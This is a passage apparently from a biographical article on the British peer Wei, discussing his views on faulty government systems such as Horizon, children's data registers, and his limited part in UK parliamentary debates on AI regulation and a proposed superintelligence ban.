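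Prediction markets, which Wei recommended in the same essay, would probably have helped the branch managers less. Prices in a market on whether Horizon would open on time, or stay in use, could have indicated success while the system's errors were leading to false accusations. Someone would have had to suspect the accounts and offer a contract on whether they were wrong, and by then an independent audit would have been quicker.

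The essay also gives an example closer to his work in Parliament, a system that wrongly accuses parents of neglecting their children. On 30 October 2025 he asked the government when it would publish its assessment of the data risks in new registers of children not in school, and whether the assessment would cover identifiers that let officials match a child's records across different services. Baroness Smith of Malvern replied that the department would publish it before the registers started, but she did not directly answer the question about identifiers. Although he asked about data rather than AI, wrongly matched records could cause errors in any automated check.

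### AI law and superintelligence

The wider debate on AI law has moved on to the most powerful models. Labour promised binding rules for their developers in 2024, and that November Kyle told Wei's committee that he would make testing before release compulsory and give the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, more independence. There was still no such law in June 2026, when the Conservative Lord Holmes of Richmond called for legislation covering AI in every sector. Supporters argued that some dangers arise during development, before any regulator of hospitals or banks can act. The Conservative Lord Young of Acton replied that more rules would favour large companies over start-ups, and Lloyd defended leaving most AI to existing regulators at the point of use. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer, to support a ban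 on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government called this the wrong approach, and a minister restated the policy of regulating most AI at the point of use (UK Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). On 30 November Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" and called for countries to agree that humans must always control AI (Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

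Wei has taken little part in this debate. He was not among the 21 speakers UK Parliament listed for Holmes's earlier AI regulation bill in March 2024, and he did not speak in the Lords debates of 8 January, 29 January or 4 June 2026. He is not known to have given a speech on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Wei's support for British AI does not show what he thinks about limiting it. In the debate of 29 January 2026, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hersey (2026) reports in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* that a minister answered that Britain would best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and using AI. Wei made a similar case for leadership in 2023, but he was talking about economic growth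 and did not mention the risks of advanced AI.

Wei's worries about faulty government computers also do not show that he sees superintelligence as a threat. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 UK lawmakers were backing a campaign by the group ControlAI to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat. Someone who wants a right of appeal against a computer's decision might support that campaign, but could just as easily think superintelligence is too remote to legislate for.
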